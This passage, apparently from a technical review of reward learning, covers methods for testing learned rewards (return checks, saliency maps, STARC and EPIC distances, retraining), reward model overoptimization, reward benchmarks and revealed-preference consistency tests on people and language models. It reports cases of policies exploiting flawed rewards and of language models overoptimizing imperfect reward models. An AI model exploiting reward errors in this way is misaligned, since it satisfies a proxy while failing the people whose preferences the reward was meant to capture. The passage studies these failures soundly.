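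The explanations also add an assumption about behaviour. When the robot asks someone to focus on the laptop, its model treats the answer as depending on the laptop alone. But one participant said they weren't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them. Suppose one path stays far from the laptop but spills the coffee, and the other passes close to the laptop with the cup upright. Someone who weighs all their concerns may well choose the second, and the robot will infer that they like having coffee near the laptop.

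## Testing the learned reward by using it

An analyst can also test the learned reward itself by scoring behaviour with it, comparing it with another reward or training a new policy on it. The quickest of these tests take a few minutes, while the most demanding requires a full training run and new human judgements.

### Scoring trips whose order is obvious

A quick first test is to pick a few trajectories that people would rank without hesitation and calculate the return of each. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for reward functions that researchers had written by hand for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine published reward functions, and the crash had the higher return under seven.

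The other two might still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated the chance $p$ of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{safe trip}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 per kilometre and −20 for a crash, and the destination is 10 km away. Staying parked earns 0, a safe trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −15, so driving is better than parking as long as fewer than four trips in ten end in a crash, or one crash every 20 km. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000. None of the nine published functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, although one of the nine was meant for a racing game.

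Designers may choose small crash penalties because a car penalized heavily for its early crashes can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

The same checks work on learned rewards. The trajectories should start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because potential shaping could otherwise change their ranking. The main weakness is that analysts test only the behaviour they think of.

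### Changing one feature

Another easy test is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the score moves. If a reward model scores written answers, an analyst could pad each answer with a sentence that repeats an earlier one. If the padding typically adds 0.5 to the score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the padded version 62% of the time. That prediction is worth checking with real people, because readers sometimes do like longer answers. If they don't prefer the padded versions, the model is probably using length as a stand-in for quality.

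*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of this kind. Some of its questions have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. The top 21 reward models in the 2025 ranking scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on these questions.

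When the inputs are numbers, the analyst can calculate how much the reward changes with each one at every moment of a trajectory. Researchers call the result a saliency map. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses such maps to examine rewards for simulated robots. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the learned reward increased slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, because fast movement and high reward happened to go together in the training data. A policy trained on this reward folded the arm and spun it very fast.

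In another task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the face from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. The effect of the spoon's position on a saliency map should have changed sign at the mouth, but it didn't. A test that changed only irrelevant features would have missed this error, because the spoon's position does matter. The analyst also has to vary the relevant features over their full range, including values that are rare in the data.

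Knox and colleagues describe a version for whole trajectories. If a trained agent does something odd, the analyst edits the trajectory just enough to remove the odd behaviour, then calculates the returns of the original and edited trajectories. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

### Distance to a reference reward

When researchers know the true reward, as they do in simulations, they can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, since equivalent rewards can look completely different. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues address this in *STARC* (2023) by removing shaping and scale before they compare. One of their methods first calculates $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from each state under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random. It then replaces each reward with

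$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Potential shaping cancels out when each action is scored by how much better it is than behaving randomly from the same state. Dividing these scores by their overall size then removes the reward's scale.

In the earlier example of the café on the way to the office, the discount factor is 0.9 and the true rewards are 1 for going straight to the office, 2 for reaching the café and 0 for continuing from there. Suppose one method learns rewards of 2, −14 and 20, and another learns 1, −180 and 200. With the first set of learned rewards, someone choosing at random can expect 20 from the café and 3 from home, because half of 2 plus half of $-14 + 0.9 \times 20$ is 3. Going to the café is therefore worth $-14 - 3 + 18 = 1$ more than choosing at random. The same calculation for every step gives:

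| Rewards for home–office, home–café, café–office | Shaping removed | Scale removed as well |
|---|---|---|
| True: 1, 2, 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| Learned: 2, −14, 20 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| Learned: 1, −180, 200 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 |

The first learned reward is at distance 0 from the truth, and the second is as far from it as possible.

An earlier measure, EPIC, doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn independently of each other:

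$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

They then calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of either reward.

EPIC can detect differences that matter only after the environment changes. In one small grid, two rewards have the same best route when every step goes where it should, but different best routes when the ground is slippery. Their EPIC distance is 0.27. But EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically in the environment the analyst cares about. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, measuring how much of one reward is lost by acting optimally for the other. This loss correlated at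 0.86 with their own distance measure and at 0.78 with EPIC.

Both distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, because noise in the estimate always adds to the distance. The estimate for two opposite rewards was 1.71, so the two pairs were in the right order, but the values were hard to interpret on their own.

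The distance also depends on which transitions the analyst samples. In a maze, Gleave and colleagues tested a misleading reward that equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.017 on data from random movement and 0.00005 on data from an expert, since neither was likely to visit the spot. On a mixture of the two it was 0.40. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues compared a reward learned from noisy labels with one learned from perfect labels. The reward from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it on data from policies trained on the learned rewards (0.164 against 0.130).

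There is normally no reference reward for what a real person wants. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other instead, arguing that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Such agreement is weak evidence if all the methods share a behavioural model.

### Training a new policy

In retraining, the analyst trains a new policy from scratch to maximise the learned reward, then judges the policy's behaviour by another standard. This tests the reward on behaviour that nobody selected in advance. In simulations, the standard can be the true reward. Otherwise it has to be fresh human judgement, because a second reward model trained on the same comparisons may repeat the first one's mistakes.

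Tien and colleagues did this for their three robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons to learn each reward:

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of trajectory as the training data. The reaching reward correctly scored a folded arm below one that touched the target, but training on that reward produced a folded arm that spun faster than the arms in the data.

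Testing a learned reward requires training a new policy on it, because the policy trained alongside the reward can perform well even when a new one does not. Gleave and colleagues learned maze rewards with two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a reward together. The policies trained alongside the rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same learned rewards averaged −27 and −31. The rewards seem to have been adequate only for the transitions that the original policies took.

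Retraining can also make a bad reward look good. As in the roadworks example, a reward that gets only the best option right can fail once that option is unavailable, so the analyst should repeat the training in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues moved a wall in their maze so that a policy trained in the old maze would run into it. New policies trained in the changed maze on a reward learned from comparisons did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward, but the two adversarial IRL rewards failed again.

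The test loses its value if the analyst keeps adjusting the reward until the trained policy looks right. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their driving studies, and all eight teams that described their process had worked this way. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may suit only the algorithm, training time and setting used during the adjustments.

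### How much optimization a reward can take

A reward may also be good enough for light optimization but not for heavy optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label the comparisons for training smaller reward models.

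The researchers optimized against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ moves the chosen answers further from what the language model would normally write. The KL divergence measures how far, and for best-of-$n$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

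With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

The first term is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second is the cost of relying on an imperfect reward model. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25 and is back to zero at $d = 5$. In terms of the number of answers, the curve looks like this:

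| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

With these values, an analyst who tried only best-of-16 would get most of the possible gain and see no sign of a decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

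Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - b\log d)$, with its own values of $a$ and $b$. It also needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Penalizing the divergence had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it.

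Even when a reward model's errors are pure noise, answers chosen for their high learned scores will, on average, have true rewards below those scores. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer with a learned score of 4 then has an expected true reward of only 2, because high scores tend to include positive errors. But the expected true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that a falling true reward needs another explanation, such as errors that get worse as the answers become more unusual, or noise with a different distribution.

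More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the best achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. Up to a constant factor, it grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, the policy improves less than it could, and if it grows faster, the policy starts to exploit errors in the reward model.

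They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the peak true reward that each could reach. The formula predicts that this 500-fold increase in data should raise the peak by only about 40%. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

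In both studies, a single score produced every label. Over-optimization can therefore occur even when the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how people choose, so finding it doesn't show that the behavioural model is wrong. The formula may also be too optimistic for real people, whose choices may not fit a single score.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

Because retraining a language model is expensive, many developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers already labelled as better or worse. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the leading benchmark, tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

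Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to improve on earlier benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts, most of which come from real users and had not appeared in other tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good predictor of how well a reward model works in best-of-16 sampling.

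The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning than to best-of-16. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all led to similar performance. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they had been built from a different language model than the one being trained. Part of the reason for the contrast may be that reinforcement learning moves the language model further from its usual answers than best-of-16 does, which has a KL divergence of only 1.8.

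Later studies found similar problems. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better language model after training. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores through longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with each of two reward models that had similar benchmark results. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving on independent tests and the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the tastes of individual users. Its ranking of reward models matched the results of reinforcement learning better than the rankings from two other personalized benchmarks did, but the rank correlation was only 0.37.

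Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model good for training. Reinforcement learning also needs rewards to differ between the answers that the language model is likely to give. Suppose a reward model gives 0.51 and 0.50 to the two most common answers and −1 to nonsense that the language model almost never writes. Even if it ranks the answers perfectly, training will be slow because the likely answers get nearly the same reward. If the variance of the reward over the language model's own answers is 1,000 times smaller, the guaranteed minimum training time is ten times longer. The same reward model can produce a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another, so no benchmark that ignores the language model can identify the best reward model for all of them.

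Some errors in a learned reward can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how training shifts probability between answers. In the simplest version of its model, the push towards an answer is the answer's current probability times its reward minus the average reward, or probability × (reward − average). Suppose a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.6 and a probability of 50%, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.31, so the push is 0.145 for the mediocre answer and about 0.007 for the best one. Training moves towards the mediocre answer and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0 would prevent this stall.

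Shang and colleagues used this theory to weight a reward model's errors by how much harm they do in training. The weighted accuracy usually correlated better with the results of training than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A reward model that undervalues mediocre answers may train a better system than the true reward would, even though it is wrong about how much people like those answers. Good results on a downstream test therefore don't show that a reward model has correctly learned what people value. A high score on RewardBench 2 is also weak evidence that a model captures the preferences of any particular group, because the benchmark relies mostly on answers that are objectively right or wrong.

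### Wrong model, too little data or poor optimization

A retrained policy may fail because the training algorithm optimized poorly, because there was too little data, or because the model behind the reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues check for poor optimization by scoring both the new policy and a known good one with the learned reward. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and a good policy scored 3.4, so the problem was the learned reward, not the optimization. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the new policy scored 191 and a good one scored 816. The learned reward ranked these two correctly, but the training algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. An analyst who has no good policy could score recordings of a skilled person instead.

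The figures of 816 and 191 came from a reward learned from 52,326 comparisons. With only 780 comparisons, the HalfCheetah reward was itself wrong, giving 1,608 to the new policy and 1,101 to the good one. Its held-out accuracy was already 97%, so that measure would not have revealed the error. Repeating the whole procedure with more data is a better way to test whether there was too little. In the reaching task, going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate only from 4% to 10%, so the amount of data was not the main problem there.

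That doesn't show that the behavioural model was wrong, however. In these experiments, a program labelled each pair correctly according to the true reward, so there were no human biases to misinterpret. The larger datasets contained more of the same kinds of trajectory, which gave the learner little evidence that fast spinning is bad. An analyst who suspects a gap in the data can ask people to compare the new policy's behaviour with good behaviour, add their answers to the data and fit the reward again. If the new reward fits all the comparisons and leads to a good policy, the data had a gap. If no reward in the assumed class fits both the old and new comparisons, the model is probably wrong.

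A missing feature can cause this kind of failure. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the trained robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant features. More comparisons can't fully repair such a reward, because it has to give the same score to a full spoon and an empty one whenever the remaining features are the same.

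A simulation can help when new comparisons are too expensive. The analyst picks a plausible reward, uses the assumed behavioural model to generate answers for the same pairs that people compared, and then repeats the reward fitting and policy training. If the resulting policy does badly by the chosen reward, the data or the optimization is inadequate even when the behavioural model is correct, so the original failure is little evidence of misspecification. If the simulated version works and the real one doesn't, misspecification becomes the leading explanation. The result may depend on the chosen reward, so it's worth trying several.

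## How often the inferences fail in real data

Evidence that reward inference has failed on real data can take three forms. People may violate an assumption of the behavioural model, the fitted model may predict their behaviour badly, or the inferred preference may disagree with an independent measure of what they want. Only the third directly shows that the inference is unsound. In the delivery game, for example, the partial return model was wrong about how people judged clips, but with enough data it still led to near-optimal driving.

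No study seems to give an overall rate of unsound inferences. To estimate one, researchers would need a representative sample of the inferences people make in practice, an independent measure of preference for each, and a count of how often the two differ by enough to change a decision. The existing evidence consists of a large literature on violated assumptions and a few field studies that compare inferred preferences with stated ones.

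Wrong predictions are the least informative evidence that an inference has failed. Standard IRL matched 63% of clinicians' decisions in the intensive-care data and 55% of pedestrians' actions in the road-crossing game, but neither figure shows how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. A model can also predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong preferences. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical pantry that learns its owner's preferences from what they eat and restocks itself accordingly. If the owner eats crisps whenever there are some in the house but would rather not have any there, the pantry can predict perfectly how many crisps they will eat next week and still buy the wrong food.

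### Two shopping trips that no reward function explains

Economists can test whether purchases fit any reward function at all, without assuming a formula for it. Suppose a shopper buys 4 coffees and 2 teas in week 1, when coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1. In week 2, coffee costs 1 and tea costs 1.5, and the shopper buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. At each week's prices, the two baskets cost:

| | Coffee basket (4 coffees, 2 teas) | Tea basket (2 coffees, 4 teas) |
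|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Week 2 | 7 | 8 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper bought the coffee basket when they could have bought the tea basket and had 2 left over, so they seem to prefer the coffee basket. In week 2 they bought the tea basket when they could have bought the coffee basket and had 1 left over, so they seem to prefer the tea basket. No fixed reward function explains both purchases if the shopper always picks the best basket they can afford and always wants more of something.

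In general, buying basket $x^i$ at prices $p^i$ reveals a preference for it over basket $x^j$ if

$$p^i \cdot x^i \ge p^i \cdot x^j$$

The preference is strict if the other basket cost less than the chosen one. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and contains a strict preference. Afriat's theorem shows that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some reward function of this kind explains the purchases.

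The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the violations are. Multiplying the left side of the condition by a small enough number $e$ between 0 and 1 removes the contradictions, and the index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ that do so. In the example the index is 0.875, because in week 2 the coffee basket cost seven eighths of what the shopper spent. An index of 1 means there are no contradictions to remove.

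The money pump index instead adds up the money a trader could make from the contradictions. A trader who bought the coffee basket at week 2 prices and the tea basket at week 1 prices would pay 15. The shopper paid 18 for the same two baskets, so the trader could make a profit of 3, or 17% of the shopper's spending.

GARP tests the optimality model. A Boltzmann-rational shopper with a stable reward function would also violate GARP sometimes, so a violation doesn't count against an inference that allows for noise.

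### Supermarket baskets and investment choices

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied the test to two years of food purchases by 494 US households. They grouped the purchases into four-week periods and found that 396 households (80%) violated GARP at least once. But the average money pump index was only about 6% of food spending, or around $13 a month. An inconsistency of this size is unlikely to reverse an analyst's conclusion about whether a household would gain from a change worth 20% of its food budget, but it could if the change were worth 2%.

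Some of the violations may not be real. The researchers used supermarket shelf prices, but households paid a different price in about 14% of transactions, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the violations and could not rule it out for any of them. Their test is cautious by design, so they also tried smaller errors. The test rejected this explanation in about 5% of cases, but only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

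In a simulation where all 494 households divided their budgets between products at random, only three or four violated GARP on average. Such a household tends to buy less of whatever becomes more expensive, which looks sensible even though no preference guides it. In these data, passing the test would therefore have been very weak evidence that a household was acting on stable preferences.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a more controlled test with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, with a different exchange rate each time. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The average CCEI was 0.881, which means a typical person's budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove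 the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

A high CCEI doesn't guarantee a sound inference. Someone who puts every point into the first account, whatever the exchange rate, has a perfect CCEI. The inferred reward function would be "wants points in the first account", although the two accounts were equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues tested for such behaviour by combining each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped. Someone who cares only about money should be just as consistent on the combined data, but the average CCEI fell to 0.733. Only 29 people almost always put everything into the same account, so most of the drop came from milder versions of the problem.

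### When consistent people look inconsistent as a group

Many datasets contain only one choice per person for each pair of options, so researchers pool people's choices and treat them as one person's. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using data from an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. In the pooled data, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%.

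Four groups of people who never make a mistake would produce the same figures:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

A mixture of rankings can't explain every pattern of choices. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the percentages of people making each choice must add up to between 100 and 200. For the snacks they add up to 181. If 90% had chosen A over B, 90% B over C and 40% C over A, the total would be 220, which no group of people with consistent rankings could have produced.

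Si checked every set of three, four and five snacks:

| Snacks in the set | Number of sets | No single scale fits | No mix of consistent people fits | Random data that no such mix would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 680 | 41.8% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 2,380 | 85.6% | 0% | 75% |
| 5 | 6,188 | 99.0% | 0% | 95% |

The last column shows that flexibility alone doesn't explain why the mixture fits. It fits every real set of five snacks but would fail to fit 95% of random data on five snacks. The 41.8% overstates the rate of real violations, because with 31 answers per pair the standard error is up to 9 percentage points, so some sets will fail by chance.

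This shows only that consistent people could have produced the data. A separate task makes it more plausible that they did. The same 31 people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times, and 26 of them never changed their answer for either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

In a much larger dataset, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original, and 29.8% of 22,400 sets of three images violated strong transitivity. When Si allowed for differences between people, the figure fell to 0.1%. The public data don't show who gave which answer, so they can't be used to check whether each person was consistent.

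Pooling is still a modelling error here, because a single set of scores would rank KitKat above Fruit Snacks, which is wrong for 39% of the people in the experiment.

### When noise looks like a paradox

Noise can also make choices appear to violate expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is the average value of its outcomes. Suppose option A pays 30 for certain and option B has an 80% chance of paying 40. Options C and D offer the same prizes at a quarter of the probability, so C has a 25% chance of paying 30 and D a 20% chance of paying 40. Under the theory, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Many people instead choose A and D, a form of the Allais paradox known as the common ratio effect.

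Researchers usually test for the effect by checking whether people choose A over B more often than C over D. This test can count a Boltzmann-rational person as violating expected utility theory, even though they follow it apart from noise. Suppose they choose A 75% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.10. The difference in value between C and D is a quarter as large, so the log-odds are 0.27 and they choose C only 57% of the time.

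*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recommends a stricter test that counts a violation only if the majority choice switches. The person in the example passes this test because they choose both A and C more than half the time. A recent survey found evidence for the effect in 78% of 143 studies. Under the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

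Even 41% may not be typical. In newer experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, which used a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the effect appears in 10% of cases under the stricter test, and its reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that earlier researchers had mostly tested a narrow range of gambles, and that the effect weakens outside it. McGranaghan and colleagues had concluded that there is no systematic effect, using a different test based on how people value each gamble. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that this test is itself biased under common models of noise, so the dispute isn't settled.

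### Counts for language models

Chawla and colleagues rejected a single score for nearly every language model and task they tested, but other criteria give very different rejection rates. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices between simple gambles from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They tested weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings on each combination of model, set of gambles and question format. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were tests of the mixture. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

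The rates were much higher when the choices were about morality. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five newer models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. There were six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices in all:

| Criterion | Sets that met it |
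|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with each answer at least 90% likely | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets of preferences fit a single ranking. If the direction of each preference were random, only about one set in 400 would. But reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

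When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. None of them matched the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can create a ranking from answers that have none:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) | 90% | 80% | 40% |
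| Second set (B beats A, A beats C, C beats B) | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, but their averages fit the ranking A, B, C. Pooling the snack data had the opposite effect, making consistent people look inconsistent. The Llama study also merged both orders of presentation before testing, so it could have missed such cycles.

A language model's choices between financial portfolios seem to show the order of its preferences more reliably than their strength. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between portfolios with different average returns and risks, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfied several axioms. All 12 scored 1 for preferring a portfolio with a higher average return and lower risk, and scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1. Scores for independence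 of irrelevant alternatives ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, because adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

The researchers also trained one model to follow a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level. This is a rare case in which they knew the preference in advance. It is also an easy case, because they had trained the model's choice probabilities to follow the same formula they used for the inference.

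### What people click and what they say they want

Field studies of social media come closer to showing unsound inferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what users would reply to, share or linger on, and so treated engagement as a sign that someone wants to see a tweet. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

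Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. An analyst who relied on time spent would conclude that people prefer the algorithm's selection, but for political tweets people said the opposite.

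The differences are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also compares two selections of tweets, so it doesn't show how often the algorithm misjudged an individual tweet.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, propose a reason for such disagreements, which is that people often click without thinking. In their model, the chance that someone engages with a post of value $u$ is

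$$P(\text{engage}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-u(1-b\,g)\big)}$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's own group and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is a bias that grows when people act quickly. Suppose two posts are both worth 2 to the user, and $b$ is 0.4. The user engages with the post from their own group 88% of the time and with the other 77% of the time. An algorithm that ignores the bias will infer that the second post is worth only 1.2. (The formula makes sense only for posts that people want to see, because for unwanted posts it would make the other group's more attractive.)

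In a laboratory experiment, people chose between films recommended by strangers with randomly assigned names. They favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices.

The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms, again asking users what they wanted to see. News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, placed posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated preferences justified. When posts were divided into quarters by how much users wanted to see them, own-race posts in the bottom quarter ranked nearly as high, on average, as other-race posts in the quarter above. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users reported choosing new friends more deliberately than they used News Feed. The results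 were similar in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that hasty clicking caused the bias.

### If the stated preference is wrong

All these comparisons treat what people say as the better measure, but people may misreport what they want. For example, they may tell a researcher that they want to see posts from another racial group because it sounds good. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same tendency should have affected the answers about new friends, where no bias appeared. They also acknowledge that no one can know someone's true preferences for certain.

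Stated preferences aren't necessarily less biased, either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own ratings. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side hardly changed. This is the reverse of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion, and it suggests that people's preference for their own political side is at least partly deliberate.

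When clicks and ratings disagree, at least one of them is a poor measure of what the person wants, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third measure would help. For example, Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, so researchers could ask people to try both feeds for a few weeks and choose one to keep. This choice would be deliberate and have real consequences, although habit could still influence it.

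### Why the rates can't be taken at face value

Some tests miss most violations. If a household's income changes much more than prices do, the household can afford everything in the richer period that it could afford in the poorer one, so no pair of purchases can violate GARP. This was common in older survey data and may be one reason earlier studies found few violations.

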